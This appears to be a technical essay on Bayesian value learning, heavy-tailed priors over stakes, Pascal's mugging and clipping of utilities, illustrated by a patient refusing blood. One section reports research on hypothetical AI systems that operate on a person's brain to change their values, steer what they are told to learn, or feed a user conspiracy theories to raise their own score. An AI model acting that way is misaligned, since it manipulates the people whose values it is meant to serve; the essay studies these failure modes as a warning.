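If $k$ is greater than 2, this approaches $(k-1)/(k-2)$ as $M$ grows. If $k$ is 2 or less, it grows without limit (at exactly 2, it equals $\ln M$). So the mean is finite only if $k$ exceeds 2, although any $k$ above 1 gives a valid probability distribution.

Even when a distribution has a finite mean, most of that mean can come from very improbable values. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the relevant formulas for the distribution of wealth. If wealth has a minimum of 1 and a density proportional to $x^{-k}$, with $k > 2$, the probability of exceeding $x$ is $x^{1-k}$, and the values above $x$ supply a fraction $x^{2-k}$ of the total. The same formulas apply to stakes that follow a power law.

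| $k$ | Probability of stakes above 1,000 | Share of the expected stakes from above 1,000 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0.003% | 3% | 1.6 | 3 |
| 2.1 | 0.05% | 50% | 1.9 | 11 |
| 2.01 | 0.09% | 93% | 2.0 | 101 |
| 2 | 0.1% | undefined | 2.0 | infinite |

With $k = 2.1$, stakes above 1,000 have a probability of about 1 in 2,000 but account for half of the expected stakes. Lowering $k$ to 2.01 hardly changes the median but raises the expected stakes from 11 to 101, and a designer would have little basis for preferring one value to the other.

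This also makes the mean hard to compute. Ramachandran and Amir's method estimates it by averaging samples from the posterior. With $k = 2.1$, a run of 1,000 independent samples has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no stakes above 1,000. The averages of such runs centre on 5.5, half the true mean, and the samples give no sign that larger values are missing. A single sample with stakes of 50,000 would raise a run's average by 50. If the mean is infinite, more sampling doesn't help, because the average keeps jumping as rarer and larger values turn up.

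The median is much steadier than the mean. Ramachandran and Amir note that the median is the best estimate of a reward if the penalty for an error is proportional to its size, whereas the mean is best if the penalty grows with the square of the error. But a designer who switches to the median no longer maximises expected value.

Ana's refusals do not thin the tail, so for very large gaps the posterior falls at the same rate as the prior. For designers who don't want to set a cap, Ramachandran and Amir also mention a prior that treats all rewards as equally likely, however large. If Ana has only ever refused, that prior doesn't yield a posterior, because the weights on larger and larger gaps add up to infinity. Their normal and Laplace priors fall exponentially or faster, which keeps the mean finite.

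### When the average does not exist

Some priors have tails heavier than any power law with a finite mean. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) considers an agent that submits a number to an unknown environment, gets a number back and has a utility that depends on the answer. Its hypotheses include every computable rule that fits the finitely many answers it has seen. The prior may take many forms, but the probability of the $n$th program must be at least some positive amount that a computer could calculate from $n$. De Blanc proves that if the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every untested input is undefined.

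The proof relies on how fast the outputs of computer programs can grow. As $n$ increases, the largest output among the first $n$ programs exceeds every computable function infinitely often. The busy beaver numbers, which measure the most that a program of a given size can do before it stops, grow in a similar way. The prior has a computable lower bound, so the reciprocal of that bound is also computable, and the largest output exceeds it infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a utility larger than 1 divided by their probability. Each contributes at least 1 to the sum in absolute value, so the sum can't converge. Finite evidence doesn't help, because some program always reproduces all the past answers and then returns something enormous.

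A later paper extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. In it, de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, lists several ways out:

- The agent could care about something other than its own perceptions, which takes it outside the theorem without guaranteeing a finite answer.
- It could have an uncomputable utility function. One that equals the length of the shortest program for the agent's perceptions is unbounded but has a finite expected value.
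- It could consider fewer hypotheses.
- It could have a bounded utility function, which de Blanc suggests may be the simplest approach and which guarantees convergence.

Both theorems concern an agent that knows its utility function but is uncertain about the world. The same construction works for value hypotheses if the system allows every computable size of stakes, gives each program a probability of this kind, and has evidence that doesn't count against larger stakes. The sum of probability times stakes then diverges even if each hypothesis has a bounded utility function, because no single bound covers them all. Suppose a program that prints $10^{100}$ is 100 bits long and the prior probability halves with each additional bit. This prior gives stakes of $10^{100}$ a probability of about $10^{-30}$, whereas the power law with $k = 2.1$ gives all stakes above $10^{100}$ a combined probability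 of $10^{-110}$.

Even with a well-defined utility function, an agent may have no best course of action. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies general utility functions for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. Its example is an agent that should take a certain action at some point but always does better by waiting one more step. The paper requires the utility function to be continuous to guarantee that an optimal policy exists.

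### Gaining by changing the person

So far the system has taken Ana's values as given and tried to learn what they are. Stuart Armstrong's post *Pascal's mugging in reward learning* considers a system that can also change them. The title refers to a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger asks someone for their wallet and promises to repay them many times over. However unlikely the person thinks repayment is, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet the better bet.

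Armstrong imagines an AI system that can perform brain surgery on a person. If it doesn't operate, the person carries on pursuing an ordinary reward function, $R_{STA}$. If it does, the person becomes a perfect maximiser of another reward function, $R_{MAX}$, which the system selects because it yields the most value after surgery. Armstrong calls that value $\Omega$.

The system then has to interpret what the person does after the operation. Armstrong uses two planners, or ways of turning a reward function into behaviour. On one, the person acts rationally throughout. On the other, the person acts rationally unless the system operates, and afterwards behaves as the surgery dictates, whatever they value. He combines these with two accounts of the person's values: either the person values $R_{STA}$ in all circumstances, or they value $R_{STA}$ without surgery and $R_{MAX}$ with it. Three combinations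 fit the behaviour:

- The person is rational throughout and really does value $R_{MAX}$ after surgery.
- The surgery has overridden the person, who still values $R_{STA}$.
- The surgery has overridden the person but, by coincidence, makes them do exactly what they would now want.

A rational person who still valued $R_{STA}$ would not behave this way after the operation. On any reasonable assumptions, the surgery has overridden the person's values. But a Bayesian system avoids assigning zero probability, so it gives the other two readings a small combined probability $\varepsilon$. Armstrong says, simplifying slightly, that the system will perform the surgery if $\varepsilon\Omega$ exceeds the ordinary value of $R_{STA}$.

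His follow-up post, *Rationalising humans*, gives the full comparison. Let $V(R,\pi)$ be the value, according to reward function $R$, of the person following behaviour $\pi$. The system operates if

$$\varepsilon\,\Omega+(1-\varepsilon)\,V(R_{STA},\pi_{MAX})>V(R_{STA},\pi_{STA})$$

Suppose that the person's ordinary life is worth 100 by their ordinary values and that $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. If surgery would reduce this to 0, it has a higher expected value than no surgery only if $\Omega$ is greater than 100,000. If surgery would reduce it only to 99, $\Omega$ must exceed about 1,100. So the system has most reason to look for changes that do little damage by the person's ordinary values and score very highly on a reward function they probably don't have.

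How large $\Omega$ can be depends on which reward functions the designer allows. Allowing another reward function can raise $\Omega$ but never lower it, since the system picks the best one. The probability $\varepsilon$ need not fall as more are allowed, because it measures a general doubt about whether surgery overrides people's values, and that doubt applies to whichever reward function the system picks. A prior that penalises large stakes would therefore help only if the designer also made $\varepsilon$ depend on $R_{MAX}$. Armstrong suggests normalising the reward functions as a remedy, but isn't sure that it would always work.

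A reader of the original post could not see where the enormous numbers came from, since the behaviour after surgery has to be humanly possible. The reply gave the example of a reward function satisfied by not eating. A person altered by the surgery can satisfy it completely, while an unaltered person falls far short of satisfying every human value. The argument therefore compares the most that can be achieved in practice under the ordinary reward function with the theoretical maximum of one chosen because its maximum is high.

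The arithmetic in the example is right if both reward functions share a unit, but nothing in the person's behaviour shows that never eating at all is worth thousands of good lives. That number is there because the designer allowed a reward function that contains it. The argument is therefore a sound warning about an unrestricted set of reward functions, but weak evidence that a system with a sensible set would want to operate.

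Capping rewards makes the surgery less attractive but doesn't rule it out. Mindermann and Armstrong describe the same choice with every reward between −1 and 1. If an ordinary life gets a reward of 0.1 per step and the altered one gets 1, surgery that destroys all ordinary value is worthwhile only when $\varepsilon$ is above 10 per cent. But the system can also choose $R_{MAX} = R_{STA}$ and operate on people so that they pursue their own values perfectly. If this raises the value of a person's life from 100 to 120, the system gains 20 whatever $\varepsilon$ is. *Rationalising humans* concludes that a system that can do this will always do it to anyone who isn't perfectly rational. Armstrong accepts this outcome if $R_{STA}$ captures everything the person values, but points out that many people value their identity and their freedom from coercion, which are hard to express as a reward function.

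Modest differences in scale can also give a system a reason to steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who chooses a career by asking a parent. If the parent says "banker", being a banker is worth 10, and if the parent says "doctor", being a doctor is worth 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 on either reward function, so asking the father is better on both. An agent in the child's position still asks the mother, because it then gets 9 instead of 1. In a simulated version where both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids asking and goes straight for the banker's money.

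If both careers were worth 1, the agent would ask the father, so a common scale removes the problem in this example. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that whenever an agent can steer its learning in this way, some relabelling of the reward functions makes it accept a sure loss on all of them. They propose making the reward function depend on facts the agent cannot influence, such as what people would have written down if they had never turned the agent on. In the surgery case, the system would serve the values the person would have had without it, so operating would no longer change which values it serves.

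Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example in which the conflicting values have the same scale. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he rates at −100 before he believes them and +100 afterward. If the system scores each step by Bob's values at the time, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so converting him raises its total score whenever there are more than two steps. Clipping values at 100 or rescaling both sets would not change this. Scoring by Bob's initial values would prevent the conversion, but if he already believed the theories, the system would keep him believing them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which values count, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

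### A huge outcome and a huge preference

When the system can't change the person, an extreme term in the average can come from uncertainty about the world or about the person's values. Suppose a transfusion has 1 chance in 100,000 of killing Ana, and she considers death as bad as 1,000,000 extra days in hospital. Now suppose the transfusion is safe, but there is 1 chance in 100,000 that avoiding blood is worth 1,000,000 extra days in hospital to her. In both cases, the expected loss from the transfusion is equivalent to 10 extra days in hospital.

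Averaging treats the two cases alike, but their numbers have different sources. In the fatal reaction case, the 1,000,000 is part of Ana's utility function, and her choices between gambles could reveal it. She would take the risk to go home 15 days earlier, but not 5 days earlier. A system that clipped the loss at 100 would take the same risk to get her home two minutes earlier, which she clearly does not want.

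When Ana's values are uncertain, she never chooses between gambles whose prizes are different sets of values. Her choices can therefore show how many days she would give up to avoid blood, but not whether a day matters equally on both hypotheses. The comparison of plain averaging with rescaling showed that this assumption determines whether the extreme hypothesis needs a probability of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 2 to prevail.

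In the example of the human and the chicken, the result depended on the unit in the same way. Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* compares such cases to the two-envelopes paradox, in which each of two envelopes seems worth swapping for the other. It concludes that the moral version has no solution, because different utility functions can't be compared.

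The opposing view is that we should handle moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. As Makins reports it, we don't use one decision theory for the weather and another for elections or financial markets, so we shouldn't use a separate one for moral uncertainty without further argument. Makins nevertheless counts the lack of a common scale among the main problems for this view.

Uncertainty about values warrants different treatment from uncertainty about facts only when the hypotheses lack a common scale. Some uncertainty about what people value is ordinary factual uncertainty. If Ana's doctors are sure how much a day at home matters to her but don't know how many such days she would give up to avoid blood, they are uncertain about a number in a known unit. Shrinking a large answer because it is large would then distort her preferences, just as clipping the fatal reaction would. If nothing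 fixes the unit across hypotheses, the designer has to choose one, and reducing the extreme hypothesis's scale doesn't override anything Ana has revealed.

Heavy tails are a problem in both cases, because a sum that doesn't converge gives no guidance, whatever its terms represent. A single hypothesis can also combine both kinds of uncertainty. If Ana refuses a blood transfusion because she believes it would deprive her of eternal life, her stakes are enormous because of what she expects to happen, even if she values each day of life no more than anyone else does. A system that disagrees with her about the afterlife has to decide whether to use her beliefs or its own.

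## Ruling out extreme stakes through the prior

The most direct way to stop an extreme-stakes hypothesis from dominating an average is to lower its probability. Suppose a designer thinks that avoiding blood can't be worth more than 100 days to anyone. A hard limit gives every hypothesis beyond 100 days a probability of zero from the start. A thin-tailed prior, such as a normal distribution, allows stakes of any size but makes large ones very improbable. A penalty divides the probability of each hypothesis by its stakes, or by some power of them. The designer can also have the system fit all the hypotheses to Ana's behaviour first, and discard those beyond the limit afterwards.

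Discarding hypotheses after the fit gives the same posterior as a hard limit, because it doesn't matter whether the system removes a hypothesis before or after multiplying by the likelihood. But discarding them afterwards lets the designer see what the limit removes. In the earlier example, six refusals raised the extreme hypothesis about Ana from 0.001 to 0.73. A system with a hard limit never calculates the 0.73, while one that discards afterwards has to throw away most of its posterior, which is a good reason to check the limit.

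### The priors of Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different kinds of problem. They draw the reward for each situation independently from one distribution unless the designer knows more. The choice of distribution therefore determines how likely large rewards are.

- The uniform prior is for a designer with no opinion. It makes all rewards between $-R_{max}$ and $R_{max}$ equally likely and excludes everything beyond.
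- The improper flat prior, which gives all rewards the same weight, does nothing to restrain extreme stakes.
- The Gaussian (normal) and Laplacian priors suit problems in which most situations have negligible rewards. The Gaussian falls as $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$ and the Laplacian as $e^{-|r|/2\sigma}$, which is much slower. A reward more than five standard deviations from zero has a probability of about 1 in 1.7 million under a Gaussian prior and 1 in 1,200 under a Laplacian one.
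- The Beta prior suits planning problems, in which most situations have low rewards and a few goals have high ones. Its density peaks at both ends of the range from 0 to $R_{max}$, and about 20 per cent of rewards fall in the top tenth. It excludes rewards above the cap but makes those just below it more likely than middling ones.

These reasons concern the structure of planning problems, not how much a person can care about something. The same is true of a prior that Ramachandran and Amir built for adventure games, which assumes that similar situations tend to have related rewards.

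Recent work still leaves the choice of prior to the designer. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood unchanged. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines its prior over all real-valued rewards, so only the prior's shape can make large rewards unlikely.

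### Why a limit has to be a ratio

Ramachandran and Amir's sampling proof caps rewards at a level that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of situations. If, as they say, the designer can scale the rewards up again afterwards, capping their size cannot limit how much is at stake.

With a fixed $\alpha$, the cap limits how consistently a modelled person can choose the better action. Suppose that there are 100 situations, $R_{max}$ is 0.01 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) derives the general bound that total value lies between $-R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. Here that range is −0.1 to 0.1, so two actions can differ by at most 0.2. If $\alpha$ is 1, even a person with the strongest possible preference picks the better action only 55 per cent of the time.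 Multiplying the rewards by a million later does not help the system recognise somebody who picks it every time.

The bound also shows that stakes can be large even when the reward per step is capped. With a discount factor of 0.999, a cap of 1 allows a total value of 1,000.

Hard limits on preference scores work the same way. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every answer's true score lies between 0 and $R_{max}$. If $R_{max}$ is 5, no answer can have more than a 99.3 per cent chance of beating another. The paper also restricts the gaps its models can learn to $2R_{max}$, which its proofs require. These limits restrict how one-sided comparisons can be, but a comparison can be one-sided even when very little is at stake.

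A limit on importance has to compare two differences in utility. For Ana, the reference is the value of leaving hospital a day earlier:

$$\frac{|u(\text{bloodless})-u(\text{transfusion})|}{u(\text{home a day earlier})-u(\text{home on the planned day})}\le K$$

If we replace $u$ with $au+b$, the $b$ cancels within each difference and the $a$ cancels in their ratio. A limit of $K=100$ therefore excludes the same hypotheses whatever units the designer uses for utility.

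The standard priors do not keep this ratio small, because its denominator can be close to zero. Suppose one reward represents avoiding blood, another represents a day at home, and the system draws both independently from the same prior.

| Prior on each reward | Chance that the first reward is more than 1,000 times the size of the second |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.05% |
| Gaussian | 0.06% |
| Laplacian | 0.1% |
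| Beta | 1.3% |

In the first three rows, the ratio has a power-law tail with $k = 2$, so its expected size is infinite. The Beta prior gives the ratio an even heavier tail because it puts so many rewards near zero. So the value of avoiding blood, measured in days, can have an infinite expected size even when every reward has a hard cap. Watching Ana choose between discharge dates makes enormous ratios less likely, but no finite number of choices makes the expected size finite, because she could have chosen at random every time and not cared about a day at all.

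Economists meet the same problem when they estimate how much people would pay for a feature of a product. They divide the weight of the feature in people's utility functions by the weight of money. According to the software guide *Utility models*, dividing a normally distributed weight by a log-normally distributed one gives a strange distribution with large tails. Economists can instead put the distribution on the ratio itself. In *Discrete Choice Models in Preference Space and Willingness-to-Pay Space*, Train and Weeks (2005) found that models with distributions on the separate weights fitted the data better than models with distributions on the ratio, but gave less reasonable estimates of what people would pay.

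A value learner can do the same by setting the value of a day to 1 on every hypothesis and putting the prior on the number of days that other outcomes are worth. The designer then has to choose a reference outcome that matters to everyone. For example, a patient who enjoys the company on the ward may not care when they go home. All that patient's other concerns are then worth a huge number of days, and the limit would exclude ordinary preferences.

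### A penalty that grows with the stakes

The best-known argument for penalising large stakes comes from the debate about Pascal's mugging. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), the mugger asks for five dollars and promises to save a googolplex ($10^{10^{100}}$) of lives. Yudkowsky discusses a "leverage penalty", under which the probability that one can affect $X$ people is proportional to $1/X$.

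The economist Robin Hanson suggested a justification. If one decision determines the fate of $X$ people, very few of them can be in a position to make it. Someone picked at random from everyone in existence therefore has a 1 in $X$ chance of being in that position, to within a modest constant factor.

The penalty cancels the number of lives. Suppose that the mugger opens a fiery hole in the sky, and that this is a billion times more likely if the promise is genuine. The expected number of lives saved is then about

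$$X \times \frac{1}{X} \times 10^9 = 10^9$$

The result would be the same if the mugger had named a larger number. Someone who follows the rule pays the mugger while remaining almost certain that the promise is false, which makes Yudkowsky uneasy. Persuading them that the promise is true would take about a googol bits of evidence, far more than human senses could deliver in a lifetime. In another of his examples, a physicist has to reject simple equations that fit every telescope observation, because the equations would allow humanity to have a googolplex of descendants.

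Yudkowsky nevertheless couldn't think of a better prior than a leverage penalty combined with a complexity penalty, although he described the problem as wide open. He also thought that anyone who sees strong evidence for something they had considered absurdly improbable should reconsider their prior instead of updating mechanically.

Hanson's argument doesn't apply to most value hypotheses. It works by counting the people who might have been the one deciding, but the million days Ana would give up are not people who could have been in her position. Every patient in the hospital could value something a million times more than a day without contradicting Hanson's count. The argument does apply if a hypothesis has large stakes because many people are affected, for example if Ana thinks her refusal protects a million others. But that is a claim about the world, and a system can doubt it without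 doubting how much she cares about those people.

A designer could still adopt the penalty for its practical effects. Suppose the two hypotheses about Ana are equally plausible apart from their stakes, which are 10 and 1,000,000. A proportional penalty sets the odds of the extreme hypothesis at 1 to 100,000. The two hypotheses then have equal influence on the recommendation, and the expected advantage of bloodless treatment is zero. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a single refusal multiplies the odds by 3.7, which is enough to make bloodless treatment the recommendation even though the extreme hypothesis still has a probability of only about 1 in 27,000. After nine refusals, the extreme hypothesis is more likely than not.

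If the hypotheses started with equal probabilities, rescaling would give the same recommendations without making the system assign a lower probability to the extreme hypothesis. The penalty also has to be steeper when the stakes can take any size, because a prior density proportional to $s^{-2}$ leaves the expected stakes infinite.

The obvious objection is that the penalty works backward from the decision the designer wants to a belief that supports it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends such priors while conceding that they look like motivated reasoning. It argues that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, has the same weakness. We cannot justify Occam's razor from experience without assuming it, yet we cannot learn from experience without some such assumption. A reader replied that many other assumptions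 would also permit learning, such as a preference for simplicity with one arbitrary exception, and the author had no good answer.

The post also considers Holden Karnofsky's proposal to base the prior on life experience, using a normal or log-normal distribution for the value of one's actions. It objects that ordinary decisions tell us little about highly unusual ones.

For human values, a designer can often do better than either argument, because how strongly people care about things is a fact about a population. If 1 patient in 1,000 would give up almost anything to avoid blood, 0.001 is the right prior when the system knows nothing else about a patient. Dividing that prior by the size of the stakes would make the system underestimate how common such patients are. Without evidence that such preferences are rare, or that biology limits how much anyone can value anything, this penalty controls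 decisions by distorting beliefs.

### Whether any hypothesis deserves zero

Philosophers have argued about zero probabilities in connection with moral theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does somebody mild harm. Doug is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism, on which telling the lie is better by 9.99. He gives the other 1 per cent to an absolutist theory on which lying is never permissible, whatever the consequences. If we represent this as an infinitely bad outcome, the expected value of lying is

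$$0.99 \times 9.99 + 0.01 \times (-\infty) = -\infty$$

Doug must therefore let the ten people die, and the same would be true if the probability were any smaller positive number than 1 per cent. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, offered two responses. One was to accept the conclusion, however counterintuitive. The other was to say that Doug makes his mistake earlier, when he gives a probability that is neither zero nor infinitesimal (above zero but smaller than every positive real number) to a theory whose contribution "swamps that of all other theories".

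MacAskill and colleagues reject assigning absolutism either zero or infinitesimal probability. If Doug gives it zero probability, no evidence could ever raise that probability, but some conceivable evidence should, such as all his intellectual peers accepting absolutism after long reflection, or God announcing that it is true. Infinitesimal probabilities depart from standard Bayesian theory, which uses real numbers. They also seem overconfident, given that Kant and Anscombe, on some readings, held absolutist views.

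Accepting the conclusion doesn't work either, because Doug should also give some probability to a theory on which failing to save the ten people is absolutely wrong. Each option then has some chance of being infinitely bad, so Doug can't rank them by expected value.

MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that factual uncertainty raises the same problem, since it's possible, for instance, that only churchgoers enter an infinitely good heaven. They expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to work for moral theories too, but admit that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory one. They also suggest treating absolutism as only a ranking of options, with no information about how much worse lying is. Doug could then combine it with other theories using a voting method that awards points for rank.

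Their other suggestion is to question how the calculation compares the two theories. It assumes that saving a life has the same value on both, which makes a lie infinitely bad on the absolutist theory. If a lie is equally bad on both instead, saving a life has only infinitesimal value on the absolutist theory. MacAskill and colleagues find the first comparison more natural but would give some probability to each. In their example, Doug should lie if the version of utilitarianism that uses the second comparison is at least 1/99 as probable as absolutism.

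The objection to assigning zero probability is even stronger in Ana's case. Evidence for the extreme hypothesis about Doug would require a revelation or a mass conversion of philosophers, but Ana might wake up and tell her doctors that the one about her is true. A system that had excluded that hypothesis would have to treat her statement as a mistake.

There is also less need to assign the extreme hypothesis about Ana zero probability. Its stakes are finite, so any probability below about 1 in 100,000 keeps it from determining the result. A hypothesis would dominate at every probability above zero only if it made avoiding blood worth more than any number of days. Plain averaging would then have the same problem as in Doug's case.

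### How quickly evidence can restore a hypothesis

A small positive probability answers the objection in practice only if realistic evidence can raise it. Suppose Ana would give up 1,000,000 days to avoid blood, while the rival hypothesis is that she would give up only 100. Her doctors learn of past decisions in which refusing blood meant losing several hundred days, so the two hypotheses predict different choices. If she answers at random one time in ten, she picks any given option between 5 and 95 per cent of the time. A single decision can therefore multiply the odds by at most 19.

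The table shows how many refusals would make the million-day hypothesis more likely than its rival. The normal and Laplacian priors have a standard deviation of 100 days, and the prior odds are the ratio of the densities at the two values.

| Prior | Prior odds of 1,000,000 days against 100 | Refusals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit of 100 days | zero | no number is enough |
| Normal | about 1 in $10^{21,700,000}$ | 17 million |
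| Laplacian | about 1 in $10^{6,100}$ | 4,800 |
| Power law, $k=3$ | 1 in $10^{12}$ | 10 |
| Power law, $k=2.1$ | 1 in $10^{8.4}$ | 7 |

At this distance, a normal prior is effectively a hard limit. The power law with $k=3$ is a better compromise. Under it, stakes above 1,000 contribute only 0.1 per cent of the expected total before any evidence, yet ten costly refusals are enough to establish stakes of a million.

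Thin tails work better when the evidence can't distinguish large values from very large ones, as when Ana refuses blood every time but never has to give up anything to do so. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) studies this situation in logistic regression, which uses the same formula as the Boltzmann rule for two options. The Cauchy distribution is a common prior whose tail has $k=2$. With this prior, the posterior mean may not exist if one variable perfectly predicts the choices. Even when the mean exists, samples from the posterior can be extremely large. In the paper, priors with lighter tails, such as the normal distribution, give more plausible results.

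How heavy the prior's tail should be therefore depends on what the system will be able to observe. If it will observe people making large sacrifices, a power law with $k$ well above 2 lets it learn from them. If it will observe only refusals that require little sacrifice, a heavy tail means the average is determined by the designer's guess about values that no choice has tested.

### When the limit excludes the truth

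Suppose the designer sets a hard limit of 100 days, but avoiding blood is worth far more than that to Ana. What the system learns then depends on whether a hypothesis within the limit can explain her behaviour.

If she has never had to give anything up to refuse blood, a value of 100 days explains her refusals as well as a value of a million. At $\alpha=0.1$, a value of 100 days already predicts that she will refuse more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The system correctly learns that she wants to avoid blood, but not how strongly. It gives good advice as long as bloodless treatment adds fewer than 100 days to her hospital stay. If it would add 150, the system recommends the transfusion, which she would have refused.

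Things go worse if her past refusals were costly. Suppose that each refusal meant 110 more days in hospital. On every permitted hypothesis, she gave up 110 days for something worth at most 100, so each refusal was a mistake of at least 10. The probability of five such refusals is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{10\alpha}}\right)^5$$

This is about $2\times10^{-22}$ if $\alpha$ is 1, and 0.024 if $\alpha$ is 0.01. A system that infers $\alpha$ along with the utilities will therefore conclude that Ana chooses almost at random. If the two values of $\alpha$ were equally likely beforehand, the odds now favour the lower one by about $10^{20}$ to 1.

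If the system applies one $\alpha$ to everything Ana does, it also discounts her other choices. Suppose she correctly chooses one of two rehabilitation clinics, and the system is comparing the hypothesis that her clinic is better by 10 days with the hypothesis that the other is better by 10 days. Her choice multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by about 22,000 at $\alpha=1$, but only by 1.1 at $\alpha=0.01$. To restore its confidence in her, the system would have to see about 72 choices in which she correctly took a known benefit of 10 days.

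Allowing a separate $\alpha$ for decisions about blood would protect the rest of what the system learns, but it would still treat Ana's refusals as noise. If the designer instead fixes $\alpha$ at 1 for everything, the posterior concentrates just below the limit. The system still infers that Ana wants to avoid blood, but it treats all five refusals as errors and recommends the transfusion the next time refusing would lose her 110 days.

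A thin tail handles a value just beyond the expected range much better. Suppose the prior is normal with a standard deviation of 50 days, which gives values above 100 days a probability of only 2 per cent. At $\alpha=1$, the five refusals move the most probable value to about 115 days. The odds are still between 3 and 4 to 1 in favour of $\alpha=1$ over $\alpha=0.01$, so Ana looks like a sensible person with an unusual preference. But if she had given up 10,000 days with each refusal, stakes large enough to explain her choices would be so improbable under the same prior that unreliability would again be the more probable explanation.

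Researchers have seen this happen with a robot. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues pointed out that learning methods infer which hypothesis is correct without testing whether any of them is. They extended this work in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), where they tested a robot arm that learns how to carry a cup. Its hypotheses covered efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

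When a person imperfectly demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table, the robot identified the right goal and inferred that the demonstration was moderately reliable. Bobu and colleagues then simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, a goal that none of the robot's hypotheses included. The robot spread its probability almost evenly over the goals it knew and inferred the lowest reliability available, so it rated the perfect demonstration as more random than the imperfect one.

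Bobu and colleagues use low reliability as a warning. If no hypothesis explains the input well, a robot working alongside a person can stop and ask what the person meant. They suggest that discarding the input and carrying on may be appropriate in other settings. For Ana, that would mean ignoring the decisions in which she gave up the most to avoid blood. A hospital system should treat the warning as a reason to question the limit, and to ask her or someone who knows her.

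A longer record can also show that random error is a poor explanation. Even at $\alpha=0.01$, twenty refusals that each meant losing 110 days would have a probability of no more than about 1 in 3 million, because a person choosing nearly at random would have accepted blood about half the time. Bobu and colleagues also expect varied input to reveal, eventually, that no hypothesis can explain all of it. But they warn that a wrong hypothesis may explain the available input fairly well, and that the system will then mistake the mismatch for slight noise. When Ana has lost nothing by refusing, there isn't even slight noise to detect, and the system can underestimate her stakes by a factor of 10,000 while predicting every decision she has made.

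## Clipping and saturating the values

Clipping avoids the mistakes that a hard limit causes in learning. The system uses each hypothesis's original utilities to work out how well it explains Ana's behaviour, so it can still recognise that her costly refusals were deliberate. It changes the utilities only afterwards, when it compares the options. If $x$ is an outcome's value relative to the reference outcome and $C$ is the cap, clipping replaces $x$ with

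$$\operatorname{clip}(x)=\max(-C,\ \min(C,\ x))$$

A saturating transform replaces the sharp corners of this function with a curve. One common choice is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. It is a stretched version of the sigmoid $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the curve that gives the choice probabilities in the Boltzmann rule for two options:

$$C\tanh\left(\frac{x}{C}\right)=C\left(2\,\sigma\left(\frac{2x}{C}\right)-1\right)$$

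*Utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining*, a LessWrong discussion about adding up people's welfare, includes a suggestion to apply a bounded increasing function such as the arctangent to the total. With the same cap and the same slope at zero, the arctangent version is $\frac{2C}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\pi x}{2C}$, which flattens much more slowly. The table uses a cap of 100.

| Original value | Hard cap | Hyperbolic tangent | Arctangent |
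|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.97 | 9.92 |
| 50 | 50 | 46.2 | 42.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 76.2 | 63.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 99.9999996 | 96.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100, to thousands of decimal places | 99.996 |

In theory, both curves keep larger values above smaller ones. In standard double precision, however, the hyperbolic tangent curve returns exactly 100 for every value above about 1,900, so the order of those values is lost.

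### Where the cap acts

The system averages an option's value over its possible outcomes and then over the hypotheses. The designer can apply the cap before, between or after these steps.

Suppose that bloodless treatment has a 1 per cent chance of working, and that if it fails the doctors will transfuse Ana anyway. On the extreme hypothesis, success is worth 1,000,000 and failure is worth 0, the same as transfusing her at once. On the ordinary hypothesis, the attempt leaves her worse off by 10 whether or not it works. The extreme hypothesis has a probability of 0.2, and $q_o(x)$ is the probability that option $o$ leads to outcome $x$.

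| What the cap applies to | Formula | Value of attempting bloodless treatment | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each outcome | $\sum_h p_h\sum_x q_o(x)\operatorname{clip}(u_h(x))$ | 0.2 × 0.01 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = −7.8 | transfuse |
| Each hypothesis's total | $\sum_h p_h\operatorname{clip}\left(\sum_x q_o(x)u_h(x)\right)$ | 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12 | attempt |
| The average over hypotheses | $\operatorname{clip}\left(\sum_h p_h\sum_x q_o(x)u_h(x)\right)$ | 1,992, reduced to 100 | attempt |

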